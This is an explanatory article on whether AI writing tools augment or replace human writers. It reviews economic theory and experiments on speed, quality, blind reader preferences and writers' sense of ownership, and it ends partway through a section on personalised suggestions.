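# Whether AI Writing Assistance Augments or Replaces Human Writers, and How Studies Measure the Difference

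## What it means to augment or replace a writer

AI writing assistance is the use of software to draft, continue, criticise or correct a text for which a person remains responsible. Today's tools run on large language models (LLMs), programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict which words come next, which lets them produce text on request. People use them for emails, school essays, advertising copy, fiction and scientific papers. The tools can support a writer, as companies and researchers often describe them, or do the writing instead, and readers can seldom tell from the finished text which happened.

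Some tools suggest a continuation in grey as the writer types, and the writer accepts it with one keystroke. A suggestion may be a few words or a whole paragraph. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), a review of 109 papers on writing tools, cites work in which sentence-length suggestions encouraged original content while paragraph-length ones mainly saved effort. In a chat tool such as ChatGPT, the writer types a request and gets back a passage, an outline or a list of objections, which they can copy, argue with or ignore. Editing tools correct or reword an existing draft. These tools differ only in their interface. The same chat tool can write one student's essay and point out a weak paragraph in another's, so knowing which tool someone used tells us little about who did what.

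AI augments writers when it makes them more capable or more productive while they still supply the ideas and the judgement. It replaces them when it supplies the ideas or words they would have supplied, or takes over their job. Task automation is narrower, with a machine performing only one step of the work. A spelling checker, for example, automates a task without replacing the writer. Whether an automated step augments or replaces writers depends on what they do with the time and attention it frees.

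### The steps inside writing

To say which step a machine took over, researchers need a list of steps. Most studies of AI writing tools borrow one from Linda Flower and John Hayes's 1981 model. Earlier accounts had treated writing as a sequence of pre-writing, writing and re-writing, but Flower and Hayes described mental processes that a writer can switch between at any moment. Planning covers finding ideas, organising them and setting goals. Translating means turning those ideas into sentences. Reviewing means judging the text against the goals and revising it. A fourth process, monitoring, governs when to switch between the others. For example, someone who writes a sentence about a budget, notices that the figures cannot be right, and goes back to rethink the project has moved from translating to reviewing to planning.

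Reza and colleagues used this model to sort the tools in their review into structured guidance, guided exploration, active co-writing and critical feedback. The 15 writers they interviewed differed over which process they most wanted to keep for themselves. The model works well for sorting tools but is less settled as psychology. In *Modeling and Remodeling Writing*, Hayes later added motivation and transcription (physically getting words down) and removed planning, reviewing and the monitor as separate processes. So when a study reports that an AI "took over translating", the researchers have chosen what counts as translating.

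The economic historian Fourie (2026), in *Writing Is Not Thinking*, splits scholarly writing into seven tasks. One is inscription, which puts content that is already decided into grammatical form, and Fourie thinks an author can often delegate it. Another is externalisation, which makes a vague idea explicit enough to inspect, and Fourie thinks delegating it is dangerous. In Fourie's example, a historian has an awkward document and two possible explanations, one familiar and one not. If she asks an LLM for a draft before she has put the problem into her own words, it will usually return a clear version of the familiar explanation. She can still change every word, but she is now comparing revisions with a finished text when she might have been building an account from the archive.

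The economist Deirdre McCloskey had objected long before to the premise behind any such division of labour, that content can be separated from expression. She argued that authors discover what they think by writing it out. Fourie partly agrees, accepting that writing forms content and that a writer therefore loses something by handing over the first formulation. The separation then holds best for a settled description of a method and worst for an original argument on unsettled evidence. That conclusion seems right, but it makes measurement difficult because the division of labour is hardest to see in the writing where people care most about it.

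### Where the idea of augmentation comes from

The hope that computers would support people's thinking without taking it over is older than writing software. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist Licklider (1960) described an informal study from 1957 in which he tried to record how he spent his working hours. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, through tasks such as plotting graphs, hunting for information and converting other people's figures into comparable units. He admitted that he had studied only himself, but he drew from the study a division of roles in which people would set goals, frame hypotheses and judge results, and machines would do the routine work in between.

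Licklider contrasted this partnership with two other arrangements. In one, the machine extends a person's arm or eye. In the other, engineers try to automate everything, fall short, and leave people to fill the gaps, so that the remaining workers "are there more to help than to be helped". An editor who spends the day tidying up machine drafts fits that description well. Licklider conceded that the partnership might not last, because machines might one day outdo the brain at most of what it does, and said this might take 10 years or 500. He also expected the contributions of person and computer to blend so thoroughly in many operations that analysts would struggle to separate them.

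Two years later the engineer Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, gave the idea its name. He defined augmenting as increasing a person's capability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. His main illustration was an architect working at a screen with a computer "clerk", but he used writing to explain how the parts of a skill fit together. He divided writing a memo into planning, developing the subject matter, composing the text, producing a copy and distributing it, with an overall "executive" capability for deciding what to do when. He then imagined a writing machine, an electric typewriter with a stylus that the writer would sweep over old typescript to have chosen passages retyped in a new order. He thought that faster rearranging would not only save typing but also let writers draft in any order and hold more complicated trains of thought.

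Engelbart's stylus copied text much like a word processor's cut and paste. Cut and paste has affected writing as he hoped, with a change to a basic step also changing higher-level ones. But the stylus copied only words that somebody had already composed. Engelbart sorted capabilities into those a person carries out unaided, those a machine carries out unaided, and those that combine the two. He put composing text in the first group or, when done with pencil and paper, in the third. An LLM can move composing into the second group by doing it unaided. The fact that earlier writing technology augmented people is therefore a poor reason to expect that LLMs will.

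In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Brynjolfsson (2022) applies the distinction to the labour market. He argues that AI complements workers when it lets them do things they could never do before. People and machines then make each other more valuable, and workers keep their bargaining power. When AI copies what people already do, it substitutes for them, and the bargaining power goes to whoever owns the machines. The trap is an economy in which most people have lost that power and have no means of getting it back. Brynjolfsson named it after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human because he blames the ambition to imitate people for pushing developers towards substitutes.

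To show why imitating human workers is a limited goal, Brynjolfsson imagines that Daedalus, the inventor of Greek myth, had automated every job in ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had unlimited clay pots and horse-drawn carts but no modern medicine. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods and the new work of making them. Brynjolfsson says businesses still favour automation, partly because giving a known task to a machine is simple and the benefit is easy to measure.

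### Why automating a task can go either way

In economists' standard account, as summarised by the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), automation has a displacement effect, because machines now do what people did, and a productivity effect, because cheaper production raises demand for the remaining human work. NBER's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation* adds that workers' share of output always falls, while demand for their labour may fall or rise, depending on which effect is larger. Brynjolfsson's example of a good outcome is the jet engine, which let each pilot carry far more passengers. Flying became cheaper, and airlines ended up employing more pilots. Suppose that an LLM halves the time a press release takes. Total hours of work would halve if clients wanted the same number of releases, but rise by half if they wanted three times as many.

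Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, think that even this is too simple, because it treats workers as if they were alike. In one of their examples, a British landscaper with poor literacy had a mentor who used OpenAI's technology to turn a garbled one-line message into a courteous email to a customer. By Brynjolfsson's test this is automation, since plenty of people can write such an email. The software removed a barrier to getting work for the landscaper, but it means more competition and perhaps lower pay for people who write for a living.

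Their formal model shows how both can happen at once. A job consists of two tasks in equal amounts, which we can think of as writing a proposal and running the project it funds. Anyone can run the project, but only skilled workers write well enough to be worth hiring. Each worker has two hours, and a skilled worker who spends one on each task produces output worth 1. Any worker can earn *w* per hour elsewhere. If an AI does the writing, it costs *c* per unit of output, and splitting the job between machine and person wastes a share *β* of productivity. An hour of anyone's work on the project is then worth (1 − *β*)(1 − *c*).

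With invented figures of *w* = 0.3, *β* = 0.4 and *c* = 0.3, the hour is worth 0.42. Unskilled workers, who used to earn 0.6 for their two hours, can now earn 0.84. A skilled writer who earned the full 1 because skilled writers were scarce also drops to 0.84. If one worker in three is skilled, total pay in the trade for every three workers rises from at most 1 to 2.52, although the skilled writers earn less. If all the workers are skilled, the AI lowers everyone's pay. The AI can lower pay even if it is never used, because an employer who could adopt it has a stronger position in negotiations.

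The model assumes that workers receive the gains, though Agrawal and colleagues state that the owners of AI might keep them. It does establish that asking whether a tool augments is incomplete without specifying whom it augments. The same problem has come up again in the newest work on the subject. *Building pro-worker AI* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) defines pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable. In *wtf is pro worker ai*, Gans replies that expertise commands a high price largely because it is scarce, so a tool that spreads a skill to more people will tend to lower its price. This objection looks strong for writing, because a tool that lets anyone produce competent prose expands what most people can do while reducing the market value of professional writers' skills.

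### The text, the writer and the market

Augmentation and replacement can be assessed at three levels. For the text, the question is who supplied the ideas and the words. For the writer, it is whether the person is more or less able afterwards, including without the tool. For the market, it is whether more or fewer people earn money by writing. Much of the public disagreement comes from people answering different questions. Fourie notes that advocates of delegation point to better and faster output, as in Noy and Zhang's timed experiment, while critics worry about skills that never form, and both can be right.

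A foundation might ask a grant writer at a small charity that runs evening reading classes for adults to explain in two thousand words why it should pay for another year of classes.

Suppose a grant writer at a literacy charity types in a title and a few keywords, and the AI writes a draft for her to edit. In this "ghostwriter mode", the AI comes close to replacing her as the author of the text, since it supplies most of the words and probably the argument, including choices such as stressing employment over the pleasure of reading. The effect on her skills depends on her experience. If she has already written a hundred applications, she may lose little, but a trainee misses the practice that would have taught her to make the case. Demand for her work could rise or fall. She can now finish three applications in the time one used to take, so the charity may approach more foundations or cut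 her hours.

Suppose instead that she writes the draft herself and asks the AI for criticism, which is sounding-board mode. The AI's criticism is that she has given no evidence that adults who enrol stay to the end. The words are still hers, though one idea came from the AI, as it might have from a colleague. If she works out how to answer the criticism herself, she has probably learned something. She has saved little time, so any gain would come from winning more grants. That would help her charity but may not help grant writers as a whole, because a foundation's budget does not grow when applications improve.

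She might instead finish the application herself and have the AI polish the English, keeping her own ideas and structure. If English is her second language, the help may be large. Fourie imagines a researcher who needs three hours to write a page of publishable prose that a native speaker could write in one. But the charity no longer pays the freelance copy-editor who used to do this work, so the same use of AI augments one writer and replaces another.

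### How an experiment isolates the effect of a tool

These guesses about the grant writer are not evidence. Comparing people who use AI with people who do not is unreliable because the two groups differ to begin with. Users may be younger, busier or worse at writing, and any of these could explain a difference in their work. In a randomised experiment, researchers assign people by chance either to use the tool or to work without it as a control group. This makes the groups alike on average in everything else, including traits that nobody thought to measure. If the groups later differ by more than luck would produce, the tool caused the difference.

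The conclusions a study can support depend largely on the comparison its researchers choose. Zwingmann, Pflanzer and colleagues, in *Between the Spark and the System*, randomly assigned 400 people to write a short newspaper article under one of two procedures. In the "automation" condition, participants entered a title, keywords and a length, then edited the draft that the AI returned. In the "augmentation" condition, they wrote the article first and used the AI only to revise it. If they tried to submit bullet points, the system asked for a full draft in their own words. Participants felt more like the author when they wrote first, but because both conditions included AI, the study cannot show whether either group felt more or less like the author than people writing alone.

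Researchers usually report the size of an effect in standard deviations, since one study may grade essays out of 7 and another out of 100. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If a control group averages 60 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and the group with AI averages 65, the effect is 0.5 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outscore about 69 per cent of the control group. With ten people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in four, but with two hundred in each it almost never would.

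An effect of 0.5 on a graded application measures a change in the text. To learn whether the tool changed the writer, researchers would have to test the same people again without it. Such trials can reveal little about the market, because a few hundred volunteers writing for an hour do not affect anyone's wages. Timed trials on a fixed task also suit automation especially well because the task is known in advance and the saving is easy to measure, which is the reason Brynjolfsson gave for automation's appeal to managers. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) proposes changing benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers score their models, to measure what people and AI achieve together. For writing, that means comparing the grade of the assisted text with the grades the person and the machine would each get alone. If the machine's own draft scores just as well, the writer added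 nothing that the graders could see, even if the tool made the writer faster.

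## Experiments on speed and quality

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) timed professionals as they wrote with and without ChatGPT, and found that the tool made them much faster and raised the grades of their work. ChatGPT was running on GPT-3.5, which newer models have long since surpassed, so the size of these effects is out of date. The experiment is still useful because Noy and Zhang also checked how much the writers had contributed, which most researchers since have not done.

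Noy and Zhang recruited 453 college-educated marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, human resources staff and managers through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each participant did two writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email, and each task took 20 to 30 minutes. Everyone did the first task unaided, which provided a measure of their ability. Half then signed up for ChatGPT and could use it on the second task if they wished. The other half signed up for Overleaf, an editor for technical documents, so that registering took both groups similar time and effort. Hardly anyone in that group went on to use Overleaf.

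Participants earned 10 dollars plus up to 14 more depending on their grades, which gave them a reason to care about quality as well as speed. The graders were experienced professionals from the same occupations who did not know who had used ChatGPT. Three of them marked each text from 1 to 7, and they earned more when their marks agreed with those of the others. Even so, they evidently disagreed a good deal about quality, since the correlation between two graders' marks for the same text averaged only 0.44, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

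On the second task, the control group took 27 minutes on average and the ChatGPT group took 11 minutes less, or about 40 per cent. Grades in the ChatGPT group rose by 0.45 standard deviations. People who had done badly on the first task gained one to two points out of seven, while people who had done well kept their grades and finished about ten minutes sooner. These figures probably understate ChatGPT's effect on those who used it, since a fifth of the group with access did not use it and between 10 and 20 per cent of the control group did.

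### What the writers added

Noy and Zhang saved a copy of each text every minute, so they could see when a large block of prose appeared at once. A third of the ChatGPT group reported submitting ChatGPT's first output unchanged, and 53 per cent said they had edited it. Those who edited stayed active for an average of 3.3 minutes after pasting, though most stopped within two minutes. Much of the editing was cosmetic, such as filling in a placeholder or moving a sentence, and those who spent longer on it got no better grades. Noy and Zhang also mixed raw ChatGPT output in with the texts being graded, and the people who used ChatGPT scored no higher on average than the raw output.

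In the control group, writers' grades on the first and second tasks had a correlation of 0.41, as one would expect if some people write better than others. In the ChatGPT group, the correlation was only 0.14. Some of that must come from people who didn't use the tool. If their grades were as predictable as the control group's, the correlation among actual users would be closer to 0.07. Writers' unaided grades were therefore almost no help in predicting their grades with ChatGPT, which makes sense if the graders were mostly marking ChatGPT's writing.

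Noy and Zhang thought this evidence could support either reading. It looks like displacement because ChatGPT took over the participants' effort with little need for their input, but it also looks like augmentation because they could do the same work much faster. Their indecision is reasonable because the answer depends on demand for the work, which a half-hour experiment doesn't measure.

### Comparing the writer, the AI and the two together

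An experiment can answer the narrower question of whether a person improves on the AI's own draft if researchers grade and compare text written by the person alone, by the person with AI, and by the AI alone. The order of the three scores is then fairly straightforward to interpret. Without the AI-alone arm, a study can only show whether the tool helped.

| Order of the scores | What it implies |
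|---|---|
| Writer with AI beats both the writer alone and the AI alone | Each supplies something the other lacks. This is the best evidence of augmentation that a graded text can give. |
| AI alone, then writer with AI, then writer alone | The tool improves the writer's text, but the writer makes the AI's text worse. On quality alone, an employer could drop the writer. |
| Writer alone, then writer with AI, then AI alone | The tool pulls a good writer down, and only a saving in time could justify using it. |
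| Writer with AI scores below both | The two get in each other's way. |

Noy and Zhang's result is closest to the second row, except that the writers' edits did not detectably worsen the AI's text. Ties like this should be interpreted with some care, because a small experiment can easily miss a real difference.

Much of the research literature uses "augmentation" more loosely than this. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), for example, uses the word for any case in which a person does better with AI than alone, and "synergy" for cases in which the two together do better than either alone. By that definition, Noy and Zhang's participants were augmented, including the third of them who pasted in ChatGPT's answer and submitted it. If augmentation requires the writer to supply the ideas and judgement, those people were replaced for the length of the task.

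Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effects from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, in fields that include medicine and programming as well as writing. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 54 of the 451 experiments also tested the AI by itself, and in those, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Most findings of a benefit from AI assistance therefore leave open whether the person was needed.

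The 0.35 shortfall comes from a harsh comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues choose the better performer after the results are in, and the higher of two noisy averages tends to overstate how good that performer is. That could explain part of the shortfall, though probably not all. AI agents also did the searching, reading and extraction, and the three researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. But the same researchers found the same pattern in 2024, with a shortfall of 0.23, in an almost entirely different set of studies that mostly used older, non-generative AI.

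The average is a poor guide to writing. In the 2024 analysis, losses were common when people made decisions with AI, and gains were more likely when they created something. In the newer data, AI alone did much better than people on decision tasks, but the two performed more similarly on creative tasks, so people had more chance to contribute. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI did different parts of the job. They suggest testing this in further experiments, since the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

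### Who writes first

In *Large Language Model in Creative Work*, Chen and Chan (2024) asked experts and non-experts to write advertising copy with and without an LLM, and compared using the LLM as a ghostwriter with using it as a sounding board. They then ran the ads on major social media platforms and counted the clicks, so the people judging the copy did not know they were doing so.

Sounding-board mode improved the non-experts' advertisements. Ghostwriter mode brought no significant benefit, and the experts did worse with it than without it. Chen and Chan analyzed the wording and attributed this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a starting point. In their account, experts who began with the LLM's draft stayed near it and wrote worse advertisements than they would have from a blank page.

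These results seem hard to reconcile with Noy and Zhang's, whose participants used ChatGPT largely as a ghostwriter and got higher grades for it. The studies' different measures may explain some of the difference. A grader reads the whole text and rewards competence, but someone scrolling past an advertisement has to notice it first, and may overlook competent copy that resembles all the other copy. Clicks are also an imperfect measure of quality, because an exaggerated claim can attract them as well as a good line can.

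The gap between strong and weak writers also narrowed in both experiments, but for different reasons. Noy and Zhang's weaker writers caught up by handing in ChatGPT's text, while Chen and Chan's non-experts caught up by revising their own, which brought it closer in meaning to the experts' copy. A narrower gap can therefore reflect either replacement or augmentation, depending on who produced the words, though researchers often present it as good news for less skilled workers.

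### Which steps the person keeps

*Designing Human and Generative AI Collaboration* (Hosanagar and Ahn, 2024) compared three ways of dividing writing between students and ChatGPT 3.5. Each of 285 students wrote a 1,000-word story by hand one day and another with ChatGPT the next, under one of three randomly assigned sets of rules. In the "Human Confirmation" group, ChatGPT did everything from finding the idea to editing, and students could only accept the output or ask for another try. In the "Human Creativity" group, students found the idea and wrote the outline unaided, then left the drafting and editing to ChatGPT. In the "Copilot" group, students could work with ChatGPT however they liked at every stage.

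Four raters scored each story from 1 to 7 without knowing how it had been produced. Stories from the Human Confirmation group scored 0.34 points below those from the Human Creativity group and 0.32 below those from the Copilot group, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. They were less interesting and less coherent, but not less original. The Human Confirmation group is close to an AI-alone arm because the rules barred students from putting their own ideas into the prompts. The results are therefore some evidence that writers using GPT-3.5 produced better stories than it did alone.

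The loss came from skilled writers, while weaker students did about equally well under all three sets of rules. In the Human Confirmation group, students' scores on the first day no longer predicted their scores on the second, much as in Noy and Zhang's ChatGPT group. When students had some part in the ideas and the outline, better writers still wrote better stories. One student in the Human Confirmation group felt "super removed" from the story, a reaction other researchers have measured with questionnaires.

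Students took 36 per cent less time on the second day, but AI may not explain all of the reduction, because everyone had practised on the first day and nobody wrote the second story without AI. The comparison between the three groups is more reliable because Hosanagar and Ahn assigned students to them at random. Total time did not differ significantly between the groups. Students who did the creative work of planning themselves spent longer on the outline but made up the time in drafting.

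A study two years later had results less favourable to the human contribution. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) passed short stories through a chain of six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. In some chains a different person handled each stage, and in others GPT-4 Turbo handled them all. In four other types of chain, people filled one role (planner, writer, reviewer or reviser) and the AI did the rest. In all, 333 people contributed to the stories, and 227 others rated them without knowing which type of chain had produced each one.

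The all-AI stories averaged 5.10 out of 7 for creativity and the all-human stories 4.35. Putting a person in any of the four roles in the AI's chain made no significant difference to the rating. The averages ranged from 4.54 with people revising to 5.33 with people reviewing, but with at most 29 chains of each kind, Li and colleagues could have missed a modest effect. The clearest human contribution was to variety. All-AI stories written from the same prompt resembled one another closely, while stories varied more when a person had written the plan. A rater who sees one story at a time cannot notice this. Doshi and Hauser's earlier work on the same trade-off belongs with the comparisons of texts.

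The human contribution to quality may have shrunk as models improved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 Turbo, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this. Each of Hosanagar and Ahn's students worked on a whole story and so had a reason to care about it. Li and colleagues' participants were strangers working in chains of six, each with up to 20 minutes for one step, which makes them a weak stand-in for a single author.

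### An AI-alone arm with paying customers

Few experiments outside the laboratory have compared human writing, AI writing, and AI drafts edited by a person. *AI Is Coming for the Marketing Department*, in Chicago Booth Review, describes the one most relevant to professional writing. Jean-Pierre Dubé and Ariel Xu ran three two-week trials with Wine Access, an online wine retailer that emails a newsletter to about 27,500 customers twice a day. Three salaried writers normally produce the newsletter and spend around three hours on each email. In the trials, some customers received the staff's emails, some received an AI's emails, and some received AI drafts that a person had edited.

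All three versions sold far more wine than sending no email, and their profits were generally indistinguishable, so the editing added cost without a visible return. In two of the trials, the AI was a model the researchers had trained on five years of the company's most successful emails. In the third, they gave Anthropic's Claude only a simple prompt, and it did slightly better than the staff, with projected annual profits of about $5.5 million against $5 million. Part of that gap is the saving on salaries. Dubé (2025), in *Marketing Analytics in the Age of AI*, described ChatGPT's untrained attempts at the same newsletter in December 2023 as "terrible", full of clichés, bad grammar and invented facts.

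This is about as clear a case of AI replacing human writers as the experiments offer, at least in producing the text, but people still did some of the work. *LLMs and e-mail marketing Follow-up Study II* (Dubé and Xu, 2025), a trial registered for February and March 2025, assigned a human fact-checker to every group, including the one that received the AI's copy. Wine Access also gave the AI the facts about each wine, so someone had already tasted it.

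### What readers choose when they do not know the author

Instead of measuring sales, other researchers have asked readers which of two texts they prefer. They hide the source because knowing who wrote a text affects how readers rate it. Mehrotra (2026), in *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*, described an experiment in which readers often rated AI stories above human ones until they learned who had written them.

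Blind preferences depend heavily on who is reading. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked writers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in creative writing to produce passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared the passages in pairs. On writing quality, the expert readers strongly preferred the human passages (odds ratio 0.13, where 1 means no preference and higher values favor the AI), while the general readers leaned towards the AI (1.82).

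Chakrabarty and colleagues then fine-tuned ChatGPT for 30 of the authors, training it further on each one's complete works. Both groups of readers now preferred the AI passages, which had an estimated 58 per cent chance of winning on quality with expert readers and 70 per cent with general ones. Fine-tuning had removed many of the clichés that put the experts off. The experts' earlier verdict therefore reflected how those models wrote by default, not the limit of what the technology could do.

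Results from other studies are similarly mixed. In *The Reader is the Metric* (2025), literary critics preferred AI stories to those of the novelist Patricio Pron only 13 per cent of the time. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants judged the human text more readable than the AI text in only about 30 per cent of pairs, and they tended to assume that the more readable text was written by a person. In the first study of *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), 51.1 per cent of the 400 participants preferred the LLM's advertisements and 48.9 per cent preferred those by human experts.

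These comparisons are between people and AI, and they leave out writers who use AI. They can show that AI text would satisfy a given audience, which makes replacement possible, but not that a good writer using the same AI would do no better. Some evidence on assisted text comes from the writers themselves. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers composed a paragraph of opinion and edited an AI's version of it. They preferred the edited AI version in 63 per cent of 4,503 cases, knowing which version was which.

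All the models tested in these experiments are old by the standards of late 2026, even where the publication is recent. Li and colleagues' paper appeared in October 2026 but tested GPT-4 Turbo, while Vaccaro and colleagues, in the same month, used GPT-6 Astra only to read the papers in their collection. A current model would very likely raise the score of the AI-alone arm, but its effect on the assisted writer's score is less clear. A better draft leaves less for a person to fix, but a better critic could be more useful to someone who writes first. No experiment described here has tested sounding-board mode with a current model.

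### What short, self-contained tasks leave out

Noy and Zhang acknowledged that their tasks suited ChatGPT well. The writing was generic, it needed no knowledge of a particular company or client, and nobody checked the facts. Participants could describe the whole job in a short prompt. Two weeks later, those who used ChatGPT in their real jobs rated its usefulness at 3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in the experiment. About a third of those who did not use it said it was no help in their work, mostly because it lacked knowledge specific to their customers or products. Noy and Zhang guessed that in the wider economy the gains in speed would be smaller and the tool would complement workers more. Newer models can search the web and read a company's files, so they can now find some of the missing knowledge if someone has written it down.

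The time saved also depends on how much of the work the AI does. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), participants brainstormed without AI, then wrote with or without an AI assistant, and were paid for originality or technical quality. Those with the assistant wrote for 18.6 minutes on average and those without it for 20.6, a saving of about a tenth. Reading, judging and revising the AI's suggestions took time. Noy and Zhang also paid for quality and still found a saving of 40 per cent, so pay alone does not explain the difference. A likelier reason is that most of their participants let ChatGPT produce the whole text.

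The three-way comparison is useful, but it has a more basic problem. To include an AI-alone arm, researchers must choose a task they can specify completely in advance, so the prompt contains everything the writer would otherwise have had to find out. Chakrabarty and colleagues gave their writers and models detailed instructions about content, and Dubé and Xu already had the wine's vintage, region and tasting notes. Such tasks favour the AI because they leave out the part of the work where a person is hardest to replace. For the literacy charity's grant application, somebody would first have to learn from the teachers how many adults stayed to the end of the course, decide whether the figure helps the case, and write that down for the AI. Preparing the prompt would therefore be a good share of the grant writer's job.

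## Questionnaires on ownership, control and voice

Graders see only the finished text, so researchers who want to know how a tool changed the experience of writing have to ask the writer. Most of them ask about psychological ownership, the writer's feeling that the text is theirs. Organisational researchers developed the concept to describe how people come to think of something as "mine", whether or not they legally own it. *The convergence paradox*, a theoretical article on generative AI and work, traces the feeling to controlling the thing, knowing it closely, and having put something of oneself into it. An AI draft can weaken all three. Someone who pastes in four AI-written paragraphs did not choose the words, may not remember what they argue, and spent perhaps a minute on them.

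### What the questions ask

A typical questionnaire lists a few short statements and asks writers to rate their agreement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). *AI Personalization Paradox* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used three statements about ownership: that the writer feels like the author of the text, is the main contributor to its content, and is totally accountable for it. The study averaged the answers into one score and measured autonomy separately, with items such as "I had full control over the writing content." *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026) asked how much ownership and responsibility writers felt, and how personally and emotionally connected they felt to the content.

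These items let a writer claim full authorship and still give the AI a lot of credit. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), a study of people writing about gratitude, also used a slider from "Me" to "AI" under the question "To whom should this text belong?" Giving more to the AI on the slider leaves less for the writer, so the same person can answer the two formats differently.

Averaging several answers makes sense only if the items measure the same thing. Researchers usually check this with Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency. If *k* items have an average correlation of *r*, alpha is roughly *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Qin and colleagues' three ownership items had an alpha of 0.91, which implies an average correlation of about 0.77. Three items with an average correlation of 0.4 would have an alpha of only 0.67, just below the conventional threshold of 0.7. Six items with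 the same average correlation would have an alpha of 0.8, so a high alpha is weaker evidence of strong correlation between items in a long scale than in a short one.

Alpha also does not show what the items have in common. Three items that all measured effort would be as consistent as three that measured ownership. A scale can combine feelings that do not always occur together. A lawyer may take full responsibility for a standard contract but feel no emotional connection to it, and Zhang and colleagues' average would put that lawyer somewhere in the middle.

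### Which step the AI takes over

The clearest evidence on when writers' sense of ownership falls comes from *From Planning to Revision* (Gero, Long and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 253 people wrote short essays with AI help in planning, drafting or revising, or with no AI. Help at any stage lowered ownership, but planning help lowered it only slightly and drafting help lowered it most. Ownership fell further where the AI had contributed more text and more ideas.

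The people with drafting help had written their own outlines, and the AI turned those outlines into prose. The drafts still brought in significantly more AI ideas than planning help did, even though planning is the stage at which writers look for ideas. An outline leaves a lot undecided. If the grant writer's outline says "classes help people find work", the AI has to supply a reason, an example and a connection to the next paragraph, and each of those is an idea. McCloskey would have expected this result. Writers who plan for themselves and delegate the prose therefore keep less of the thinking than they might suppose.

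The essays got better as the AI contributed more. The following figures come from a machine-written summary of the paper and are best treated as approximate. Ownership fell by 1.65 points with an AI draft, and participants credited the AI with 27 per cent of the ideas and 57 per cent of the text. Quality averaged 7.27 out of 9 with an AI draft and 5.69 without AI. Essays written with AI help in planning or revising hardly differed in quality from those written alone. If those figures are right, none of the arrangements gave writers both a better essay and the feeling that it was theirs.

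Participants estimated the shares themselves, so the shares are not independent of the ownership scores. Feeling distant from an essay may lead people to give the AI more credit for it. The finding about outlines would be stronger if someone had traced the ideas in the essays to their source.

The order of work seems to matter as well as the amount. In *PeerPen* (2026), a study of a tool that helps people reply to others in online mental health communities, some participants described their role as cleaning up the system's text. One said it would have worked better for the AI to refine what they had written. Another, who wrote first, felt secure in their ownership but described the work as a "50-50 effort". These remarks come from a small number of interviews, but they agree with what Zwingmann and colleagues found about writing first.

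### Less effort and less ownership

Zhang and colleagues tested much lighter AI help than Gero and colleagues did in their drafting condition, and still found a substantial drop. Their 176 participants, all with at least an undergraduate degree, each wrote three professional texts of 200 words or more. They had no AI help with an email proposing a business partnership. For a project proposal, they could press a button to get a suggested next sentence from GPT-4o. For a cover letter, they had the same button, but the AI was presented as "Emma", a coach for style and tone. Each suggestion was a single short sentence that appeared only on request and stayed grey until accepted.

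About 30 per cent of the words in the assisted texts came from AI suggestions that the writers accepted. Ownership was 1.03 points lower for the proposal than for the email, and 0.85 lower for the cover letter. Those gaps are roughly 0.7 and 0.6 standard deviations, judging by the spread of the scores. Average ownership of the assisted texts still stayed above 4, the middle of the scale, so most participants still regarded the text as their own. Their answers varied more for the assisted texts than for the email.

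Workload scores, from a NASA questionnaire on how demanding a task feels, fell by about 0.9 points out of 7. Participants made about half as many edits but did not reliably finish sooner. They were more satisfied with the assisted texts, even though raters gave the proposals slightly lower marks than the emails and found no clear difference for the cover letters. Ownership fell while satisfaction rose, so a company that surveyed only its users' satisfaction would have missed the decline.

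The type of help is confounded with the genre. Nobody wrote a proposal or a cover letter unaided, so any difference from the email could come from the AI or from the kind of document. Zhang and colleagues varied the order of the tasks, which addresses fatigue and practice but not genre. People may feel less attached to a proposal than to an email. For the cover letter, they applied for an invented job using invented experience, which may also have made the text feel less personal.

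Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their results as effects of each combination of genre and help. AI probably caused much of the drop, since Gero and colleagues also found a drop when everyone wrote the same kind of essay, but its size is less certain. Zhang and colleagues' study also gives no good reason to think that presenting the AI as a coach protects ownership, because the small difference between Emma and the generic tool could be due to the difference between cover letters and proposals.

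### When personalisation helps

The comparison of personalised with ordinary suggestions is cleaner because Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned half the participants to a version of the tool that adapted to their style. GPT-4o extracted five features of style from a writing sample that each of these participants supplied, and the tool used those features when writing suggestions. Personalisation raised ownership ratings by 0.43 points.

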